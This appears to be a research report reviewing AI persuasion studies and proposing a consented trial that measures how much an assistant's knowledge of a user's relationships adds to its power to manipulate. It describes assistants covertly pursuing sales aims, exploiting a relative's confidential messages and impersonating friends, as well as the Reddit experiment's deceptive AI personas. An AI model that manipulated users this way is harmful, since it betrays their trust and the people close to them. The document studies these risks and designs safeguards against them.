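*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. However, arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief, a reassuring difference that the averages concealed.

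Relationship knowledge could plausibly create a susceptible minority, since only a few users have a debt or quarrel that bears on a given decision. One reason to doubt that such a minority exists is that people seem to respond to political ads in much the same way. But Coppock and colleagues tested this by comparing groups such as Democrats and Republicans, which would not reveal a susceptible 2% scattered across both parties.

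### People outside the conversation

Evaluations usually record effects only on the participant. The turnout experiments suggest that this can leave out a large part of the total effect. Nickerson found that 60% of a canvasser's effect passed to the housemate, and Bond and colleagues estimated that Facebook's message produced more than four times as many votes through close friends as directly. If Maya buys the fund and her sister then buys it on her recommendation, a test that follows only Maya will miss the sister's purchase.

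But misleading claims may not spread as well as a reminder to vote. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations with an AI. The posts improved greatly when the AI had argued against a conspiracy theory but changed little when it had argued for one, even though participants' belief had risen. People may hesitate to repeat in public what they privately find plausible, though they might be less cautious when talking privately with family.

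An AI could also try to influence the people around a user. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could target someone's close allies and social media as well as the person, and that people are often bad at resisting a belief that many people they trust hold. No experiment has tested this. The tactic would require an AI that reaches several people in the same circle, as a popular assistant already does. For example, Maya's sister may be the person most likely to warn her about manipulation, but she could be getting advice from the same assistant.

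Some harm to other people doesn't depend on whether the persuasion works. If the assistant uses what Maya's sister wrote in confidence to try to sell Maya a fund, it has misused those words even if Maya refuses to buy.

### Opinions and actions

Many evaluations measure only opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. The strongest evidence comes from two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026). The experiments drew 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both.

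Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them, without revealing this aim, to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. A control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

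| Outcome | Effect in the first study (8,000 people) | Effect in the second study (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organization instead of an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donation from the participant's own bonus | +£0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicks on a dull task that raised money, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

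The effect on clicks was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty, but signing rose fairly consistently across petitions.

The researchers found no evidence that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

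These figures compare versions of the chatbot, so they don't show that the people who changed their minds failed to sign. They are also imprecise because there were so few versions. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, wide enough to include a moderate or even strong link.

The ranking of the strategies is more convincing evidence. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6. A model free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly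 among those who already had.

A near-zero personalization premium on policy opinions may not carry over to requests for money, secrets or action. The facts about tuition fees are the same for everyone, so a model can argue about them well without knowing the listener. But someone who already agrees with a request may need a reason to act today, a plan that fits her week or a reminder of a promise, rather than more facts. These depend on her life, and Maya's assistant could find all of them in her messages. Whether Maya reveals a secret, such as her job search, may depend more on trust than on argument.

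The strongest objection comes from the same experiments, in which all eight strategies worked and the best produced only 7.5 points more signatures than the worst. If almost any encouraging conversation gets sympathetic people to sign, knowing about their relatives may add little. Signing a petition is also free, and the donations involved pennies. No one has measured how much this knowledge adds when the action is as costly as investing $8,000, and the effect could be large or close to zero.

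### Attention that researchers pay for

Paid participants have to listen to the AI, but most people outside a study don't. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure and ignores whether people think it is legitimate for a campaign to approach them with an AI. Huxiu mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

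Some US campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections tried chatbots that text voters and can hold thousands of conversations a day (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Even at the earlier cost estimate's optimistic rate of one changed vote per 20 conversations, the campaign would change one vote for about every 1,200 voters it texted. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary campaigning was one in 800.

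This objection is much weaker for an assistant that Maya opens several times a day, because she is already paying attention to it and the subject only has to come up.

Knowing they are in a study could bias participants in either direction. Some may report a change of opinion because they think the researchers want one, which would inflate the measured effect. Others may resist because they know what the AI is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether such knowledge reduces persuasion, using 60 policy stances for which earlier AI conversations had been especially persuasive. Telling people about the chatbot's persuasive intent and showing them its instructions reduced persuasion, whereas a label alone had little effect. Experiments that tell participants the AI's aim, as Lin and colleagues' did with voters, may therefore understate the effect of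 an assistant with a hidden aim, such as a sales target.

Participants also hear no one argue the other side, so the studies probably overstate persuasion on contested questions. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory, and in an election, rivals would be quick to make such corrections. Maya has no one to correct her assistant, so she would have to raise objections herself, which Tomaino found people less inclined to do with an AI.

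### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under more natural conditions, in a preregistered field experiment that gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

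Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equaled 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the covert effect would be at most about 0.085, so even the top of that range would be only a third of the open conversation's effect. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

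The covert effect depends on how often the policy came up and how well the arguments worked when it did. If it came up for one participant in ten, and the covert arguments then worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. If it came up for everyone, the covert arguments were about a tenth as effective as the open conversation. Voters are fairly safe from this method in both cases, but Maya is much safer in the second.

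The result is evidence against the idea that short tests miss a large effect that builds up over weeks. It also suggests that a company would gain little by having its assistant slip in opinions on subjects users rarely raise.

Kalla's study is much weaker evidence about a private aim. Few people regularly discuss economic policy with an assistant, but many ask for help with money, work and family. If Maya asked whether to buy the fund, the exchange would resemble the open conversation more than the covert one, except that she might not know who profits from the answer. An always-on assistant could also raise the subject itself and mention her debt to her sister, which is relevant to her savings but hardly to her view of an economic policy. The outcome differs too, since the study measured attitudes and the aim here is a purchase.

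Even so, 0.36 standard deviations is not a forecast of how Maya would respond. People may be more careful with $8,000 than with an opinion, and she can look up the fund's fees elsewhere.

### Why the effects are hard to find outside studies

Skeptics argue that if AI were as persuasive as these experiments suggest, its influence should be visible by now. Tadepalli notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. Yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing towards Republicans would have made the polls overestimate Democrats. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

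The election results are weak evidence. The failure of AI-made ads doesn't show that conversations with AI fail, and nobody could distinguish a shift of about a point from the national swing and ordinary polling errors. The influence operations are stronger evidence, because their operators had a strong incentive to make AI persuasion work. The experiments also contain a hint of the problem. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that Lin and colleagues' chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate but seldom changed how they planned to vote.

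One experiment did find an effect outside the laboratory. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) describes how researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. These comments changed more minds than human users' comments did. The readers didn't know they were in a study, so the result can't be due to a wish to please researchers. But they had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, which fits the skeptics' view that the hard part is getting people to listen.

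Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also takes that view, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the hard part. But Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect, and treats manipulation as different. Tadepalli limits the argument to politics and social media, and leaves out cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Neither argument is very reassuring about an assistant that someone already consults every day.

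### Harms that leave few records

There is no public record of the bad private decisions that AI has talked people into, as there is of election results. Fraud statistics are the nearest substitute. The FBI first counted losses linked to AI in its report on 2025, recording $893 million across 22,364 complaints (PPC Land), about 4% of all reported losses.

Reported losses were small in the categories closest to impersonation and simulated intimacy. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), complaints linked $19 million of romance-scam losses to AI, about 2% of the $929 million that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) listed for that category. PPC Land reports just over $5 million in losses from "distress scams", in which criminals can clone a relative's voice.

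These numbers count only complaints that mention AI, so they leave out victims who never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages. This weakens the support they appear to give the skeptics. All 34 of the recent scam insiders interviewed for Gressel and colleagues' study reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, which is hard to reconcile with a share of 2%. Some of those losses probably appear under investment scams, where complaints linked $632 million to AI. The FBI also acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

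Many victims never report a fraud. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, puts the true figure between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion (ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*). The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, the same ratio as for online crime as a whole, so the federation appears to have scaled up the reported losses, which would add little independent evidence about AI.

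Reported fraud losses fall unevenly across victims. An FTC official told Congress that the rise in reported losses since 2020 came largely from people who lost $100,000 or more (PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*). Among older adults, losses above $100,000 make up roughly 68% of the money reported lost, according to a summary by Particle.news. An average across all targets would reveal little about this kind of harm, just as the average shift in a persuasion test would reveal little about a few large ones.

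None of these statistics would include Maya if her assistant talked her into a fund that was legal but didn't suit her. She would have no crime to report, and she might never find out why the assistant had brought up her sister.

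## How to build an evaluation that includes relationship knowledge

A randomized trial is the best way to learn what relationship knowledge adds to an assistant's ability to manipulate users, because public records reveal little about the private decisions an assistant influences. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The design below is a proposal, except where a named source has recommended or used part of it.

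### The effect to measure

The relationship-knowledge effect is the change in a person's belief or action when a model has relationship knowledge, minus the change when it has only ordinary personal data. The model, its goal and the length of contact have to be the same in both cases. Written as a difference of expected outcomes:

R = E[change | profile and relationships] − E[change | profile only]

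E is the average over everyone randomly assigned to that condition. A profile contains facts such as age, job, politics and personality. R is narrower than the personalization premium because it excludes whatever the profile adds by itself.

To estimate R, researchers would randomly assign people to groups, called arms. The percentages below are invented examples of how many people in each arm might buy Maya's fund.

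| Arm | What the assistant has | Buy the fund (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No personal data, and it talks about recycling | 4 |
| Generic | No personal data, and it promotes the fund | 10 |
| Profile | The participant's profile | 10.5 |
| Scrambled | The profile and somebody else's relationships | 10 |
| Relationship | The profile and the participant's own relationships | 13 |

In this example R is 13 − 10.5, or 2.5 percentage points. The neutral arm, a kind of control Hackenburg and colleagues used, shows how much the assistant persuades people overall, which here is 9 points in the relationship arm. It isn't needed to calculate R.

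The four arms that promote the fund need the same instructions, reply length and reply speed, and researchers should choose the generic pitch in a pilot with other participants. Wellyanto and colleagues similarly recommend that studies of AI imitations of real people include a version without personal data and test each component, such as the message archive, because a model's general conversational skill could explain much of their own result.

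### What the scrambled arm isolates

Besides giving a model information about a person, a record of their relationships makes the model's input much longer and may lead it to talk about family and feelings. The scrambled arm has these side effects too, so the difference between it and the relationship arm comes from the record being true of this participant.

The closest precedent is *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues. It tested 14 models on messages from fictional users that invited the model to agree when it shouldn't. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while a profile of a different user changed it little.

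A long conversation with personal content, however, raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points even when it came from a different user, while an equally long conversation about math and science lowered it by 1.45 points. Without a scrambled arm, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of the assistant reading anybody's private messages for the effect of it knowing the participant's relationships.

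The experiment measured what models wrote, not whether it influenced anyone, but it shows what a trial of persuasion would have to control. The effect of the matching profile shrank to 3.87 points when 32,000 tokens of math and science separated the profile from the user's message, so the trial's true and scrambled records should be the same length and in the same place. The effect also ranged from 0.3 points for one model to 21.4 for another, so a result for one assistant may not apply to others.

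Real participants may stop trusting an assistant that gets their relationships wrong, for example by mentioning a brother Maya doesn't have. The scrambled arm will then do worse than the profile arm, as it does in the table, and comparing the relationship arm only with the scrambled arm would overstate the effect, at 3 points instead of 2.5. One remedy is to add an arm with true facts about people who matter little to the participant. Maya's assistant would know about her neighbor and her coworker Ines but not her sister. Comparing this arm with the relationship arm would show how much the assistant gains from knowing who matters to her.

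### Repeated contact and assumed identity

Researchers can use a factorial design to vary the length of contact as well, with half the people in each arm talking to the assistant once and the other half talking to it on five days. This shows whether relationship knowledge helps more once the user and the assistant have a history.

The single-contact group should receive the request on the first day and the other group on the fifth. The seven-day trial with an invented friend lacked this comparison. Both groups should then answer follow-up questions the same length of time after the request. Since more people will drop out of a five-day study, the analysis should include everyone assigned to each group.

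Testing an assistant that poses as a participant's friend needs a separate, more restricted trial, because it deceives the participant about a real person and could damage the friendship. The friend would have to agree to the impersonation and approve each message in advance. Researchers could then randomly choose whether a harmless request, such as picking a charity for a £1 donation, comes from the friend, from the assistant posing as the friend, or from the assistant in its own name. They would need to record whether the participant believed the message and what they did, since the effect of impersonation depends on both.

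### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two equal arms, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

δ is the smallest effect the trial should be able to detect, and σ is the residual standard deviation, the spread in people's answers that their earlier answers don't predict. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.

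Asking participants for their opinions before the conversation as well as after it can save a lot of money, because the study then needs fewer people. Suppose ratings after the conversation, on a 0-to-100 scale, have a standard deviation of 25 and correlate at 0.6 with the earlier ratings. Adjusting for the earlier ratings reduces the standard deviation to 25 × √(1 − 0.6²), or 20. This lowers the number of people needed per arm to detect a 1-point effect from about 9,800 to about 6,300.

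Finding out whether R is larger after repeated contact takes many more people, because it requires a difference of differences:

(relationship − profile, repeated contact) − (relationship − profile, single contact)

If individual answers have variance σ², the average of n people's answers has variance σ²/n. When a trial with N people compares two halves, the difference between their averages has variance σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2), or 4σ²/N. A difference of differences combines four averages, each from N/4 people, so its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4), or 16σ²/N. This is four times the variance of the simple difference, so the trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size.

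| Effect to detect (points) | People per arm | Total for two arms | Total for a difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 50,200 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 250 | 500 | 2,000 |

A reasonable target is to detect an R of 2 points at each length of contact. With the generic, profile, scrambled and relationship arms at both lengths, this takes eight groups and about 12,600 people, plus the neutral arm. The same trial could detect an average R of 1.4 points across both lengths, but a difference in R between single and repeated contact would have to be at least 2.8 points to be detected.

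Even this trial would be too small to detect an effect of 0.43 points, the amount that ordinary personal information added in the 2025 experiments. Detecting an effect that small would take about 34,000 people per arm. A trial with 250 people per arm would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a null result would be weak evidence of safety.

Measuring effects on actions usually takes a larger sample than measuring effects on opinions. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share of people who make a purchase takes about 1,400 people per arm, compared with 250 for a 5-point shift in ratings.

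### Where the relationship data could come from

Recruiting thousands of people for a chat is routine, but getting an accurate record of their relationships is much harder. These records come from three main sources.

| Source | What it is best for | Cost to validity | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting pairs or groups of friends | Measuring effects on real people and their friendships | Leaves out strained and unequal relationships | Messages may mention outsiders |
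| Donated message archives with third parties removed | Studying years of real history | Loses much of the relationship knowledge | Contacts haven't agreed and may still be recognizable |
| Invented graphs with simulated users | Finding out what a model attempts | Can't establish effects on real people | Almost none |

Wellyanto and colleagues recruited ten groups of three friends, all of whom consented, for the part of their study without AI. They measured tie strength by averaging each pair's ratings of their relationship. A persuasion trial could recruit and measure this way, and also ask both friends whether the assistant's record was accurate. But these volunteers came from one American campus, and 22 of the 30 studied computer science. Friends who sign up together are also likely to be on good terms. Maya might bring her sister, but not her manager or the friend she quarreled with,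 so the trial would leave out much of what a manipulator could use.

Donated archives include messages from people other than the donor. The archive used to imitate the study's lead author contained his messages with 2,949 people, none of whom had explicitly agreed to its use. He was the only researcher to see the raw messages. He replaced names with codes, removed sensitive conversations by hand and later destroyed the processed data. The work was also emotionally hard because he had to reread exchanges with former partners and with friends who had died.

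These safeguards protect contacts but can remove what the trial is supposed to measure. Removing sensitive conversations would remove Maya's quarrel and her debt. Removing everything other people wrote would have deleted 61% of the messages in the author's archive. If researchers remove only the names, Maya will still recognize her sister, and so might anyone else who knows the family. European privacy law exempts what people do with their own correspondence at home, but Wellyanto and colleagues think the exemption is unlikely to cover research.

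Invented people avoid these problems and allow much larger tests. *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a persuasion benchmark, includes 58,023 simulated dialogues. In each set-up, the same model plays the person being persuaded and, in a separate call, judges whether the persuasion worked, so the simulated reactions and the judgments could reflect the same mistaken idea of how people react. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users were poor substitutes for individuals.

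The most sensible order is to start with invented people, find out which tactics models attempt, and rule out the dangerous ones before real people take part. Consenting groups of friends could then supply the main estimate of R. Donated message archives are best kept for questions that neither method can answer, and analyzed on a system that keeps the messages on the donor's device.

### What went wrong on Reddit

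Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on the Reddit debate forum ChangeMyView. AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder.

The research summary *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of AI-written comment. For generic comments, the models received only the post. For personalized comments, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had previously changed people's minds. A poster whose view has changed can award the comment a "delta". Personalized comments received one 18.0% of the time, generic comments 16.8%, comments from the specially trained model 9.0% and human comments 2.7%.

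The experiment provides little evidence about personalization. If the 478 posts analyzed were split evenly among the three kinds of comment, the 95% interval for the 1.2-point advantage runs from about −7 to +10 points. The researchers also excluded 583 posts because they were later deleted. If some kinds of comment made people more likely to delete their posts, the comparison would be biased.

None of the forum's members had agreed to take part. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The profiling model's instructions falsely stated that users had given informed consent and donated their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

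The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They had checked every comment for harm, and the university called the risks minimal. Critics replied that the damage went beyond individual comments, because a forum for honest argument depends on members trusting that they are talking to people.

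The feasibility argument for studying people without their knowledge has some force when the aim is to measure how ordinary forum users respond, because people who know they are in a study may be wary. It is weak when the aim is to compare personalized comments with generic ones. Participants can agree to a study of persuasive AI without knowing which version they will get, and any wariness would affect responses to both. A trial of relationship knowledge makes the same kind of comparison, so it doesn't need unwitting participants either.

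Oversight failed too. The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The university says the lead researcher left before the experiment began and that responsibility lies with the researchers (Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). According to The Decoder, the forum's moderators said the team switched to personalization without another ethics review. The researchers eventually apologized and decided not to publish.

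### Protecting participants and their friends

In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) compare these studies with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The medical rules allow a trial only if no safer method could answer the question, and they require researchers to use the lowest effective dose and protect people outside the trial. In a trial of relationship knowledge, those people are the participant's contacts.

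The evaluation could use harmless requests. For example, the assistant could promote one of two invented funds, and participants could then choose whether to invest a small bonus, as in the finance task that Akbulut and colleagues used. *The Hidden Puppet Master* describes similar limits, with everyday questions and no extreme or illegal harms. The argument for a harmless request may still hurt someone, as a reminder of a debt may hurt Maya whatever the assistant is selling. The mildest version would start with pleasant facts, such as a sister's recommendation, and let participants and their friends mark subjects as off limits. This would probably understate what an unscrupulous persuader could achieve.

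**Consent of contacts.** Everyone whose messages the assistant reads should agree beforehand and be able to withdraw later. US rules let a review board waive consent only under several conditions, including that the research couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, as Sen and colleagues explain. Researchers who can recruit groups of friends would struggle to meet that condition. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments from the Reddit experiment, argues that individual consent may not be enough in an online community. It suggests consulting the community, disclosing AI authorship and prohibiting impersonation in forums for debate.

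**Debriefing.** Participants may not know the assistant's goal during the trial, so they need a full explanation afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed people with a video and written information, and checked their understanding with a compulsory quiz. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone exposed to potentially false claims received corrections. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes revealing a chatbot's strategies in stages and letting people withdraw their data. A trial of relationship knowledge should also show participants which facts about their friends the assistant used and which it left out. If it had told Maya that her sister thought her timid but omitted the sister's warning about the fund, Maya would need to see both of her sister's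 messages.

A correction on the last day may not be enough. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment in which just asking people about conspiracy theories increased belief in them by 3%, though the effect mostly disappeared when the questions also offered another explanation. Researchers should therefore contact participants again some weeks later to check for lasting harm.

**Stopping rules.** In Wellyanto and colleagues' study, a facilitator watched every AI session and could stop it if the system revealed something about a third party. A larger trial could use software to flag conversations for staff. Staff would end a conversation if the participant became distressed or if the assistant made a threat, revealed a friend's secret or discouraged contact with someone. An independent board should be able to stop the whole trial and should have to approve any change to the design. Because some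 friends would quarrel even without the AI, the board should compare the number of new quarrels in the relationship and generic arms.

Sen and colleagues also recommend screening participants for vulnerability. Screening protects the people most likely to be hurt, but it also excludes some of the people manipulation would affect most, so the trial would understate large individual effects.

### What to record

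At least seven outcomes are worth recording.

| Outcome | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Belief | A rating from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation |
| Costly action | Whether the participant invests or gives up real bonus money |
| Disclosure | How many private facts the participant reveals that the assistant didn't have |
| Contact with friends | How often consenting friends talk in the month before and the month after, and how both describe the friendship |
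| Persistence | The same rating a month later, and whether the participant would reverse the decision |
| Upper tail | The share of people whose ratings rise by more than 40 points |
| Propensity | How often the model uses relationships as a lever when nobody has told it to |

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* recommends that researchers measure behavior if they want to draw conclusions about it. People's impressions are a poor substitute. In the paper's two experiments, the chatbot versions from which people felt they had learned most also tended to change support for the petitions most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. But the correlations between how much people felt they had learned and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. Hölbling and colleagues similarly warn that asking people how persuasive a message seems may overstate its effect.

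Counting large shifts can also take fewer people than comparing averages. Suppose again that only 2% of people rise by 50 points, and that ratings otherwise vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20. If we ignore the limits of the scale, the share who rise by more than 40 points would increase from 2.3% to 3.6%. A trial could detect this with about 2,500 people per arm, whereas detecting the 1-point change in the average would take more than 6,000. Researchers have to choose the threshold in advance, or they could pick whichever one gave the most striking result.

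Measuring propensity requires separate conversations in which the model isn't told to manipulate. In some, it should get ordinary instructions to help, and in others, a sales target. The judges need to see the participant's record as well as the conversation. They should also count helpful uses of relationship knowledge, such as telling Maya about the sister's warning, so that a developer can't get a good score just by having the assistant ignore her family.

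### From the results to a risk estimate

A trial measures what happens when an assistant tries to influence someone. To estimate how many people this affects, researchers also need to know how often it would happen outside the trial:

additional decisions = users × access × attempt rate × exposure × effect

The table applies this to an assistant with 4 million users. All the ranges are invented.

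| Factor | Meaning | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Share of users whose assistant can read their messages | 25% | 75% |
| Attempt rate | Share of those users whom it tries to influence through their relationships in a year | 0.1% | 5% |
| Exposure | Share of those attempts that reach the user during a relevant decision | 20% | 60% |
| Effect | Additional share of people who act because of the relationship knowledge | 0.2 points | 5 points |

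Multiplying the low values gives less than one additional decision a year, and multiplying the high values gives 4,500. But the four factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range covers 90% of the plausible values, the factors are independent, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range is about 3 to 600, with a midpoint of 42.

The attempt rate accounts for more than half of the uncertainty in this example, and the effect for just over a third. Even if the effect were measured perfectly, the top of the estimated range would still be 67 times the bottom. Auditing what assistants do in practice could therefore narrow the estimate more than another persuasion trial would. Exposure matters too, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* suggests that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle to influencing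 their behavior with AI.

The factors in this calculation may not be independent, since a persuader who learns which users are easiest to influence will target them more often. If the trial's average already includes people who ignored the assistant, multiplying it by exposure counts their inattention twice. If the trial can't rule out an effect of zero, the range has to include zero, which a bell curve on a logarithmic scale doesn't allow. R covers only what relationship knowledge adds. To estimate the assistant's total influence, researchers would instead use the difference between the relationship and neutral arms.

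The evaluation also needs separate estimates for a company, a fraudster and an unintended habit of the model. A fraudster may have access to very few accounts but try to exploit every one, while a company may have access to millions and try rarely. The harm also differs, since having savings stolen is worse than buying a slightly worse fund. Akbulut and colleagues recommend reporting a profile of a model's results instead of a single score. For Maya's assistant, the profile would give a range for each kind of persuader and each kind of decision. It would also list separately any cases in which the assistant misused what her friends had written without changing what she did.
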